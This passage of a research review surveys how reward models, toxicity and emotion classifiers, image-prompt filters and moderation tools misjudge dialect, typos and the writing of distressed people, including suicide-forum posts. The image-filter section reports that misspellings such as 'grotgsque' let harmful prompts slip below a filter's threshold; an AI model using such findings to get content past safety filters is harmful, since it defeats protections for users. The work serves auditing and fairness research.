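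The stereotype research is closer to this report's question because the nonstandard text in it is the user's. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* reports a supplementary test in which researchers altered about a quarter of the words in standard tweets by randomly adding, deleting or replacing letters or whole words. The damaged tweets evoked the same racial stereotypes about half as strongly as African American English did (0.048 against 0.097), although they were much harder for the models to predict. One model's average perplexity was 882 on the damaged tweets and 339 on the dialect.

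This suggests that part of the prejudice is specific to African American English, so a distressed person who writes in another variety wouldn't trigger it. Models may also attach some unflattering traits to anyone whose text is full of errors, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which date from 2019 or 2020, and from random errors, such as "bWe" for "be", that look little like the typing of an upset person. The researchers also point out that some of the random changes, such as deleting "is", reproduce features of African American English by accident, so even this weaker effect may be partly about dialect.

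The remedy for dialect prejudice isn't safe to apply to distressed messages either. An evaluator trained to respond identically to these messages and their edited versions could learn to ignore the second "i cant" along with the missing apostrophe.

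## Reward models, dialect and typing noise compared

Damaged tweets evoked weaker stereotypes than dialect did, but that test used language models from 2019 and 2020. Researchers have since compared dialect with typing errors in newer models, and some have tested reward models directly on misspelled text. By several measures, typing errors disrupt a language model about as much as dialect does, but they harm its answers less. In the test closest to a distressed person's situation, typos in the prompt lowered 11 of 26 evaluators' confidence about which of two replies was better. All the errors in these studies are artificial, and most prompts are ordinary questions, such as how to clean a showerhead.

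### Dialect beside random typing errors

*The Dialect Tax*, by Elle of the University of Oxford, uses 1,200 reasoning problems in programming, logic, math and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. Elle also added typing noise to the standard versions by replacing, inserting or deleting random characters and by scrambling the capitalization.

One comparison concerns what a model would learn from each version. In training, a model predicts every token of a text, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters to improve those predictions. The gradient is the list of adjustments for a given text. Elle computed gradients for nine models and measured the cosine similarity of pairs, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Two unrelated problems in standard English served as the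 baseline:

z = (average similarity of the pairs − average similarity of unrelated texts) / standard deviation for unrelated texts

A negative z means the two versions of a problem have less similar gradients than two different problems do. The last column of the table shows the typical ratio of the altered text's perplexity to the original's.

| Compared with the standard version | Average similarity | z | Perplexity ratio (median) |
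|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated standard text | 0.57 | 0 | – |
| 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | −1.06 | 1.36 |
| Extra characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 | −1.40 | 1.58 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 | −2.58 | 2.06 |
| African American English | 0.35 | −2.64 | 1.65 |
| Random capitals | 0.34 | −2.88 | 1.41 |
| Alternating capitals | 0.29 | −3.36 | 0.92 |

By this measure, translating a problem into dialect changes the gradient about as much as deleting 15% of its characters, and more than switching to a different problem. Elle concludes that models learn less easily from dialect than from unrelated standard text.

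The comparison with unrelated text is less alarming than it seems, because a gradient reflects the prediction of every token and so depends on spelling and grammar as well as content. Alternating capitals changed the gradient most, even though they leave every word intact. Different problems in the benchmark can also share a format, and the planning problems repeat the same instructions.

The perplexity results are somewhat different. All nine models had higher loss on the dialect versions, by an average of 0.56 nats. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so this gap multiplies perplexity by e^0.56, or about 1.75. A problem with a perplexity of 8 in standard English would have a perplexity of about 14 in dialect. A quality filter that discards text above a perplexity cutoff between those values would discard only the dialect version.

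The late-night message about the sister is missing five apostrophes and one letter, roughly 6% of its characters. Deleting 5% of characters at random raised perplexity by a factor of 1.43 on the same benchmark. The message's omissions would probably raise it less, because "cant" and "doesnt" are common in the text models are trained on.

High perplexity didn't mean that a model failed to understand the text. When Elle had chatbot versions of the nine models solve the problems, dialect reduced accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points. Typing noise and translation into other languages reduced it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points, although deleting 15% of the characters had raised perplexity more than dialect did. So these models could mostly understand text with typing errors, at least in reasoning problems. The study doesn't establish why dialect reduced accuracy more. It may be because a dialect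 version can phrase the whole problem differently, while random errors don't change the word order.

### Ten reward models without a consistent penalty

Elle used ten reward models to score the correct answer to each problem as a reply to both the standard prompt and a version that differed only in dialect, then subtracted the dialect score from the standard one. Elle did not give the misspelled problems to reward models, so the comparison with typing noise covers gradients, loss and accuracy but not reward scores.

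Five of the ten models scored the answer significantly higher after the standard English prompt, three scored it significantly higher after the dialect prompt, and two showed no significant gap. The direction also varied by task. Across all ten models, scores averaged 0.43 higher with standard English for programming and 0.14 higher with dialect for planning. Scores for logic problems were slightly higher with dialect, and math showed no significant difference.

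Pooled across all the models, the effects within each task were small (d of at most 0.25), but individual models could have larger effects. The largest average gap, 0.48 points, came from Skywork's reward model built on Qwen3 8B. Its t-statistic was 14.42 over 1,200 problems, and dividing by the square root of 1,200 gives a d of about 0.42.

Under the preference formula, a lead of 0.48 points corresponds to a 62% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply. This is only an illustration, because the formula compares two replies to one prompt, while Elle compared one reply after two prompts. The significance of a point also varies between models. When the ten models scored single tokens, the standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0.06 to 3.97, so a half-point gap would be about eight standard deviations in one model and an eighth of a standard deviation in another.

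The bigger limitation is that Elle scored only one reply per problem, so the results can't show whether dialect in the prompt changed the ranking of replies.

The results suggest that not all reward models penalize nonstandard language. Even two closely related models from the research institute Ai2 differed. The one built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favored standard prompts by 0.41 points, while the one built on the version Meta had trained to follow instructions favored dialect prompts by 0.19.

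The choice of underlying model can affect more than how a reward model scores dialect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Llama favored language about "agency", while those built on Google's Gemma favored language about "communion", even when the preference data and training method were identical. A developer who wants to know how a reward model treats distressed writing therefore has to test that model.

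Elle also scored individual words and word fragments as replies to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens that occurred only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless" (average d = 0.27). The reward models therefore probably don't simply penalize informal words. The result is only weak evidence that they favor them, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect.

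### Typos in the prompt and the replies

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models directly on typing errors. They took items from RewardBench, the test used in the 17-model dialect study, and altered them in 28 ways. They then checked how often ten evaluators still ranked the better reply higher. Seven were ordinary reward models, and three were language models that compare two replies and pick the better one.

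Several of the alterations imitate typing errors. In one, the researchers replaced a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard in 30% of words, turning "ocean" into "pcean", for example. In another, they deleted one word from the prompt and from each reply, which is the closest any test comes to a disfluency.

| Alteration | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Range across the ten evaluators |
|---|---|---|
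| Wrong neighboring letter in 30% of words | 4.7 | −6 to 17 |
| Extra letter in 30% of words | 4.9 | −5 to 18 |
| Missing letter in 30% of words | 3.4 | −5 to 11 |
| One missing word per text | 1.9 | −1 to 4 |

Individual models varied widely around the averages. A Skywork model built on Gemma 2 27B fell from 83% to 66% with the wrong neighboring letters, while another model, QRM, rose from 75% to 81%. The three AI judges lost 2 to 6 points.

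The density of errors is close to that of the late-night message, where 6 of the 24 words have a nonstandard spelling. But five of those six are only missing an apostrophe, so they are much easier to read than "pcean".

Most of the evaluators lost more accuracy when a language model paraphrased the prompts and replies into correctly spelled text than when the text had keyboard errors. The loss from paraphrasing was often 10 points or more. Some of it may be justified, since a paraphrase can improve a bad reply or spoil a good one. Still, the result suggests that the scores depend on wording in general and not just on errors.

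Wu and colleagues altered the prompt and both replies together, so their results can't isolate the effect of errors in the prompt. This is the main weakness of their test, and the 17-model dialect study has the same problem.

### Typos only in the prompt

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. It tested 26 reward models and AI judges on another collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. One of its ten alterations added random typing errors to the prompt and left both replies unchanged. One prompt became "Can you telJ me a very easy to way cean a showerhead?" (the misplaced "to" was in the original).

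They measured each evaluator's confidence rather than counting its wrong choices. Confidence here is the probability that the preference formula gives to the better reply. If typos in the prompt shrink that reply's lead from 1 point to 0.8, confidence falls from 73% to 69%, although the better reply still wins.

On ordinary chat prompts, typos significantly reduced the confidence of 11 of the 26 evaluators, with effect sizes (d) between 0.20 and 0.39. The 11 did not include any of the three general language models used as judges, and confidence rose in two of those three, though only marginally in one. This is the best available evidence that typos in a prompt can affect how reward models compare well-written replies, and that many evaluators are robust to them.

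Some reward models may react to any unexpected string of characters, not only to misspellings. A meaningless web link at the end of the prompt significantly reduced the confidence of 13 evaluators, and a random username reduced that of 12. Extra spaces around punctuation affected only three.

An effect size also doesn't measure how often an evaluator chose the wrong reply. If an evaluator's confidence in the right reply fell from 95% to 94% on nearly every prompt, the effect size would be large, but its choices would not change.

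To test whether such weaknesses affect the chatbot, Zang and colleagues picked five sensitive and five robust reward models and trained two chatbots with each, one on clean data and the other on data with altered prompts and replies. GPT-5 then compared the answers of each pair. The more sensitive the reward model, the worse the chatbot trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But the altered data combined typos with many other changes, including changes to the replies, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of misspelled prompts.

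None of these studies tested an evaluator on calm and distressed versions of the same message. Random typos are fairly similar to misspellings like "tel", but they don't reproduce the repetition of "i cant", the run-on sentences or the despair, any of which could change which reply a reward model prefers.

### The biases that researchers look for

Most research on reward model bias looks at the chatbot's replies, probably because a chatbot can learn to exploit biases in how its replies are scored. If long replies score well, it learns to write them, but it can't raise its score by changing how users spell.

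Shinoda and colleagues examined five features: length, the number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models for bias related to length, expressions of uncertainty, the position of an answer, flattery of the user's opinions, and resemblance to the style of particular language models. Neither list includes disfluency.

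Some of these biases could still matter to a distressed person. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An honest reply to the late-night message would need some hedging, since a chatbot can't know how the sister will react. A reward model that penalizes uncertainty might give a higher score to a reply that promises the talk will go well. The test used questions with factual answers, so this is a guess about emotional conversations.

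Attempts to remove a bias can also create the opposite one. Developers trained several newer reward models on data meant to eliminate the preference for long replies. Fein and colleagues found that some of these models penalize length enough to choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

### Removing a bias from a finished model

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require retraining. Before a reward model computes a score, it represents the prompt and reply as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect these lists for replies with a certain feature, such as hedging, and for the same replies without it. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, p, which they scale to a length of 1. They then remove the part of h that lies along that direction:

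corrected h = h − (p · h) p

If h were just the two numbers (3, 4) and p were (1, 0), the corrected list would be (0, 4). The correction reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard test. The flattery and model-style biases were harder to reduce, apparently because no single direction captures them.

Shinoda and colleagues use a related method. They identify the neurons (small computing units inside the model) whose activity tracks a feature, and hold those neurons at their typical values. This barely improved accuracy when the better reply had fewer exclamation marks. One reward model stayed at 85.6%, and another rose from 71.1% to 72.2%.

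A researcher could look for a "typing error" direction in the same way, by comparing prompts with and without errors while keeping the replies fixed. Removing that direction would help only if errors move some replies along it more than others, since an equal shift leaves the ranking unchanged. The prompts should be calm messages with errors added. If they were real messages from distressed and calm people, the direction would reflect despair as well as misspelling, and removing it could make the reward model less responsive to both.

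*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of what to correct. Given a new set of conversations, it estimates how strongly a reward model's scores depend on features such as length and confidence, then edits the model's final scoring layer to weaken the strongest dependencies. The version that combines several corrections raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. But the method picks the features without knowing which replies are better. Shorter replies may be better in conversations with people in crisis, and the method could weaken a justified preference for them.

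### Training a model to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues' own remedy comes closest to what untidy prompts would require. They trained a reward model on replies that people had rated, together with a paraphrase of each reply, and minimized this quantity:

(score of reply − human rating)² + 10 × (score of reply − score of paraphrase)²

Suppose people rated a reply 4, and the model scores it 4 but scores its paraphrase 3.5. The first term is 0 and the second is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so training pushes the two scores together. On ordinary chat items, the alterations in reWordBench reduced accuracy by 15.3 points for a conventionally trained model and by 7.9 points for the new model. The benefit extended to kinds of alteration that weren't in the training data.

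On safety items, which test whether a model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate, the new model lost 5.8 points of accuracy when the items were altered, compared with 9.2 for the conventional model. The loss was smaller mainly because the new model was less accurate on the original items (78.9% against 84.6%). It was also less accurate on the altered ones (73.1% against 75.3%). Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data didn't explicitly include safety examples. A developer who used this method for crisis conversations would need to check that the reward model had become more accurate and not just more consistent.

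The researchers also tried paraphrasing prompts instead of replies, but this worked less well in early tests. For distressed users, the prompt is the part that varies. A better-suited version might pair each message with a copy that corrects "tel" and the apostrophes but keeps the second "i cant". Training could then penalize changes in the difference between two replies' scores, rather than changes in the scores themselves. It would ignore shifts that move both scores equally and correct only those that shrink the better reply's lead or make that lead depend on spelling.

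## Toxicity and emotion classifiers that misread dialect

Toxicity and emotion classifiers label what the user wrote, whereas reward models usually score the chatbot's replies. A toxicity classifier is a safety classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be abusive or offensive, and an emotion classifier estimates which feelings a text expresses. If someone in pain writes bluntly, a toxicity classifier could label the message as abuse, and an emotion classifier could label it as anger. Most of the evidence of these mistakes concerns dialect. One study compares dialect with typing errors, and only a few studies look at conversations about mental health.

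### How raters' labels became classifier errors

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets widely used to train hate speech detectors. Crowdworkers had labeled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to have labeled it offensive in the first collection (r = 0.42) or abusive in the second (r = 0.35).

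These correlations don't prove that the workers were unfair. The first collection came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate speech database, so its dialect tweets may contain more offensive words than dialect tweets in general.

Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it hadn't seen. The first labeled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of white users. The second labeled non-abusive tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. The workers had judged all these tweets harmless, so the classifiers added errors of their own to any bias in the labels.

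The first classifier's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it was higher for tweets in African American English (94.3%) than for the others (87.5%). With a false-alarm rate of 46.3% on inoffensive dialect tweets, the classifier could reach that accuracy only if at most about 12% of the dialect tweets in the test were inoffensive. The false-alarm rate is therefore based on a small part of the test data.

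Sap and colleagues then ran the first classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. On average, it rated tweets by African American users 20.0% likely to be offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white users. This gap shows bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the researchers assumed but did not test.

Perspective, a toxicity detector from a unit of Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 95%.

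The researchers also tested whether information about dialect changed how crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets. When asked whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time if they weren't told the dialect, 33.1% if they were, and 30.1% if they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the text was the same in all three conditions, so part of the "offensiveness" in the training data depended on what raters knew about the writer. Raters might also label a message differently if they knew it came from someone in crisis, but the researchers didn't test that.

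### False anger and missed sadness

Emotion classifiers make a similar mistake with anger. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) used tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They measured how strongly each tweet was marked by African American English instead of sorting tweets into two dialects. Software scored each tweet from 0 to 1 on 15 features, such as a missing "is", "be" for habitual actions, and "done" for completed ones, and the average was the tweet's dialect density. A tweet that scored 1 on one feature and 0 on the rest would have a density of 0.067, just below the researchers' 0.07 cutoff for high density.

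The study used 875 tweets, about half of them with a high density of dialect features. The reference labels for the high-density tweets came only from the three annotators who were African American and spoke the dialect, and about a quarter of these tweets had a label from just one of them. All 12 annotators shared the labeling of the low-density tweets.

SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, found anger in 25% of the low-density tweets and 60% of the high-density tweets that weren't angry according to the reference labels. Three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, had lower rates of false anger overall, but their rates were also 2.3 to 2.8 times as high on the high-density tweets as on the low-density ones. For disgust, three of the four models had ratios between 2.3 and 2.9.

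SpanEmo's 60% depends on a very low threshold of 0.05 for counting an emotion as present, so many of the false alarms may have been weak guesses. The threshold can't explain the result for GPT-4o mini, which named the emotions directly. Overly strict reference labels are also an unlikely explanation, because the African American annotators generally saw more anger than the others did.

The high-density and low-density tweets were not matched pairs, however, so they probably differed in more than dialect. Two of the 15 density features, the n-word and compounds such as "random-ass", involve a slur or profanity. These features influenced the labels of the models, and of the annotators who didn't speak the dialect, more than the labels of the annotators who did. The models may therefore have reacted more to strong words than to grammar, which would make the result more relevant to a distressed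 person who swears.

For distress, missed sadness may matter more than a false label of anger. SpanEmo missed sadness at 3.1 times the rate in the high-density tweets as in the others. It missed 32% of the sad tweets overall, which would mean about 48% of the high-density ones and 16% of the others if the sad tweets were evenly split between the two groups. The other three models had ratios of 1.3 to 1.5. GPT-4o mini found only 31% to 46% of the sad tweets overall, depending on the instructions.

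The sadness result is less certain than the anger result. One annotator saw no sadness and another saw strong sadness in 26 of the high-density tweets, but in only 4 of the low-density ones. Dorn and colleagues counted the disputed tweets as sad, so a model that labeled them not sad was marked wrong even though a speaker of the dialect had also seen no sadness in them.

Too few of the tweets were fearful to give a result for fear and dialect. The models did badly on fear across the whole sample. Annotators found fear in only about 2% of the tweets that SpanEmo labeled fearful, and GPT-4o mini found at most 44% of the fearful tweets.

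These errors can also distort research on distress. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used SpanEmo to measure emotions in tweets and TikTok posts from eating disorder communities. If the classifier mistakes strong language for anger in these posts as well, the communities would look more hostile and less sad than they are.

### Image filters with opposite errors

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) compares how filters for image generators treat the same requests in different dialects. These filters block prompts for violent, sexual or otherwise harmful pictures. The researchers collected 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in Standard American English and used a language model to translate each one into five other varieties of English. The table shows how often the open-source classifier NSFW-T and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompts.

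| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts flagged by OpenAI's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

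NSFW-T blocked many more harmless prompts in some dialects. It gave a toxicity score of 0.07 to a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on "rumpled sheets", and 0.69 to a version that had the laptop "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets". OpenAI's tool flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety. It missed 70% of the harmful ones in standard English, perhaps because its categories don't cover everything the researchers counted as harmful, and slightly more in dialect.

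The main weakness is that nobody who speaks the dialects wrote or checked the translations. The researchers had a second model translate every prompt back into standard English and found little change in meaning. But when they measured the similarity between each harmless prompt and its translation, the average for Chicano English was 0.61, only slightly above the 0.56 average for two different standard English prompts on the same kind of subject. Some of the difference between the translations and their originals must reflect spelling rather than meaning, but the translations least like their originals produced the largest increase in false alarms.

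In the audit's most useful test for distressed writing, the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they were about as far from the originals, in a language model's representation, as the dialect versions were. The errors changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point. They also made NSFW-T catch 0.7 to 6.6 points fewer of the harmful prompts, and OpenAI's tool 0.3 to 2.8 points fewer. One harmful prompt described a family dinner where someone turns into a "grotesque, fleshy monster". NSFW-T scored it 0.77, but with "grotgsque" and "flesy" the score fell to 0.13, below the threshold of 0.5.

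Typing errors mainly made these two filters miss harmful content rather than flag harmless text. If safety classifiers for chat respond in the same way, errors in a message from someone in crisis would be more likely to hide the danger than to get it flagged as abusive. But image prompts are very different from such messages, and a third filter, LatentGuard, flagged harmless prompts 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points more often when they contained errors.

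The dialect errors may be fairly easy to fix. When the researchers trained a filter only on standard English, its false alarm rates in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. But the test prompts resembled the training prompts, and the retrained filters classified nearly all of them correctly, so the filters would probably do worse on prompts written by people.

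### Do false alarms and missed harm share a cause?

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that reward models, safety classifiers and quality filters do penalize the language of genuine distress. They say classifiers judge harm by vocabulary and surface form when they should judge what a message does. As a result, classifiers flag harmless text that looks like abuse and miss abuse that doesn't. For example, "Don't tell your mum about our chats" contains no harmful words, whether a stranger sends it to a child or an older sibling sends it about a surprise present.

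Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages. Some of the test sentences were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as replies that quoted a hateful remark to condemn it. Others were hateful without any slur, profanity or explicit insult. The last column of the table is the probability that a system gives a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing. (The keyword list has no scores, so its figure is its balanced accuracy.)

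| System, tested in English | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Ability to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

Individual native speakers scored 0.99 on the English sentences. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than native speakers. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems still rely largely on form.

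The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A system could perform poorly because it relies on alarming words, because it interprets the sentence poorly, or because its makers trained it for something else. The last three systems classify requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their other main claim, that a system built to recognize behavior would do better. They also have a commercial interest in that claim, since all three are founders or advisers of a company that develops such systems.

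The image filter audit partly supports the argument that filters respond to wording regardless of meaning. When prompts were in African American English, NSFW-T's flag rate rose by about 16 percentage points for harmful prompts and about 17 for harmless ones. The filter got no better at telling the two apart, as one would expect if the wording alone raised the scores. But reliance on wording doesn't explain why the same dialect made OpenAI's tool slightly less likely to flag harmful prompts. The direction of the effect presumably depends on which words were associated with harm in each filter's training data.

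The audit also shows that classifiers do not always penalize unfamiliar English. Indian English had almost no effect on NSFW-T, and Jamaican English halved its false alarms. Random typing errors, which are also unfamiliar, barely changed its false alarm rate.

It is also unclear how often the same system makes both errors with the same people. PolyGuard flagged more of the harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and only in Hindi did it miss more of the hateful ones. SpanEmo overpredicted anger and underpredicted sadness in African American English, but Dorn and colleagues don't report whether it labeled sad tweets as angry. In the image audit, the false alarms and the missed harm mostly came from different filters.

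Even if the two errors have different causes, fixing one can worsen the other. Raising a toxicity classifier's threshold would flag fewer people who swear in despair, but it would also miss more abuse that others send them.

### Swearing, capitals and blunt phrasing

Swearing is probably the feature of distressed writing most likely to produce a false label, but the risk depends on the word and the classifier. Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test of four hate speech detectors, which classified harmless profanity such as "That's a great fucking idea" almost perfectly but were right about only 18% to 40% of harmless sentences in which people used a slur for their own group. This is probably because harmless swearing is common in training data and reclaimed slurs are rare. A good hate speech detector may therefore accept "i cant fucking do this anymore" but flag a similar sentence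 with "my ass" in place of "I".

A general toxicity classifier may still give swearing a high score, which could be correct by its own definition of toxicity. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scores obscenity, insults and threats separately. A despairing message can be obscene without insulting or threatening anyone, so the harm comes from a platform that treats every high score as abuse. An emotion classifier may also be right to label a message as angry, since people's text messages became angrier in the days before a suicide attempt. The label becomes dangerous if it leads whoever acts on it to miss sadness or fear.

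None of these studies tested capital letters, so it is unknown whether "I CANT DO THIS" gets a higher toxicity score than the same words in lowercase.

Classifiers can also miss distress expressed in blunt but ordinary words. "I cant go on like this" contains nothing obscene or hostile, so a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag it, and a classifier that looks for alarming vocabulary could overlook the danger. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026), a language model's labels often missed suicidal thoughts in posts that were short, indirect or ambiguous.

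### Toxicity scores on mental-health conversations

No published study seems to have compared a classifier's judgments with human readers' judgments of which first-person posts by people in distress are abusive. The largest set of scores comes from *The Tone of Awareness* (de Arruda, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026), which applied Detoxify to the text of 28,341 TikTok videos about mental health. The median toxicity score was close to zero for every topic, including depression and two groups of videos in which people vented. A separate classifier rated the same topics as mostly negative in sentiment, so Detoxify doesn't simply treat unhappy language as toxic.

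A small share of the videos scored high, but without human labels we can't tell whether they were abusive or Detoxify misread them. Many of the videos also came from awareness campaigns, and people who record a video for an audience may express themselves more carefully than someone who types a message late at night.

Some researchers have treated toxicity as a sign of suicidal thinking. *Explainable Predictive Model for Suicidal Ideation During COVID-19* describes a filter that kept only Reddit posts with negative, sad or fearful emotions and a toxicity value above 0.5. This filter would have removed suicidal posts written in calm language, which is common in suicide notes.

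In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three moderation tools on transcripts of 258 counseling sessions, the closest test of moderation on real talk about distress. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2% of the material and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 28%, but about nine tenths of its flags were for "specialized advice", which therapists are expected to give. All three tools therefore did not flag most of the clients' talk about their problems.

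A tool that flagged nothing would never penalize distress, so a low flag rate isn't proof of understanding. The researchers compared the flags with their own labels of harmful or inappropriate responses by therapists. OpenAI's tool had caught 9% of those responses, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Balanced accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.53 for all three, barely better than guessing.

Flagged conversations can be hard to judge. In one, a client says they are "pretty angry", then describes pushing their sister out of the way. The tools don't show which words triggered a flag. The push is a minor act of violence, but a therapist would want to hear about it, and a chatbot that ended the conversation there would fail the client.

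People who run support forums allow this kind of talk. For *Moderating Mental Health*, McCosker (2022) interviewed seven moderators and managers at three Australian mental-health organizations where software ranks messages by urgency. One said that staff had let members use the forum as "a bit of a vent space" during the pandemic. McCosker argues that the software should also detect signs of resilience and mutual support, so that moderators don't see a member's frustration only as a risk.

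## Moderation systems tested on posts from a suicide forum

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged very little in counseling transcripts, but it made the opposite mistake on posts from a suicide forum, rating too many as emergencies. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) ran the tool on 516 unedited posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The study therefore tests the tool on real crisis writing, not on dialect or artificial typos. Without corrected copies of the posts, it can't isolate the effect of errors in the writing.

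Krishnan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 report that more than 1.2 million users a week have chatbot conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots that took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state every year.

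Krishnan and colleagues argue that measurement should use grades, because a yes-or-no flag doesn't tell anyone how to respond. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who run competitions in suicide-risk detection reached a similar view in 2019, arguing that a yes-or-no flag picks out more people than anyone has the capacity to help.

### Four levels of severity

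A psychiatrist sorted the posts into four levels, based on a scale that clinicians use to assess suicide risk. Each level corresponds to a different response.

| Level | What the post contains | Suitable response | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Concern for someone else, or a general mention of suicide | Make resources available | 127 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, without a plan | Talk, plan for safety and follow up | 54 |
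| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts with signs of planning or urgency | Prompt evaluation | 123 |
| Attempt | An attempt, a farewell or immediate danger | Emergency care | 212 |

The late-night message about the sister would probably count as Ideation, since "i cant go on like this" is hopeless but contains no plan.

OpenAI's tool returns scores between 0 and 1, so Krishnan and colleagues converted them into levels in two ways. In the simpler version, they took the higher of two self-harm scores and set cutoffs at 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70. In the other, they used a weighted average of three scores. They compared both versions with language models that received a prompt written by the same psychiatrist. The prompt defined each level and explained distinctions such as the difference between a passive wish to die and a plan.

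The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged posts that deserve the flag) with recall (the share of deserving posts that get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four levels, so the 54 Ideation posts count as much as the 212 Attempt posts. In the last column of the table, Behavior and Attempt are grouped as high severity and the other two levels as low.

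| Method | Four levels (macro F1) | High vs. low severity (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool, weighted version | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| Word-frequency classifier trained on the posts | 0.400 | 0.858 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinical prompt | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to choose the higher level if unsure | 0.526 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o, clinical prompt | 0.509 | 0.724 |

About 65% of the posts were high-severity, so a program that gave every post that label would score 0.787, only modestly below the 0.860 for OpenAI's tool. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did about as well as the tool. Still, the tool clearly didn't treat raw crisis writing as noise.

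### Too much alarm from one system, too little from others

The weighted version of OpenAI's tool wrongly put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt category. Its published scores imply that it rated at most about 45 of the 212 Attempt posts too low. So at the top of the scale, it overrated the danger at least twice as often as it underrated it. If untidy writing made the tool miss distress, underrating should have been more common.

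Part of the exaggeration may come from the cutoffs, which Krishnan and colleagues set by hand. A higher cutoff for Attempt would have put fewer posts in that category. The tool's scores also measure confidence, which is a poor guide to severity. A post that plainly states a wish to die but mentions no plan can score high because it is clearly about suicide.

The prompted language models graded better overall, but they tended to underestimate severity, which is the more dangerous error. Even when prompted to choose the higher level if unsure, Gemini recognized only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts and rated the other 118 too low. GPT-4o's score of 0.724 is lower than it would have earned by labeling every post high-severity, so it must have placed some high-severity posts in the lower half. The finding that OpenAI's moderation tool overestimates severity therefore does not apply to every evaluator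 that reads raw crisis writing.

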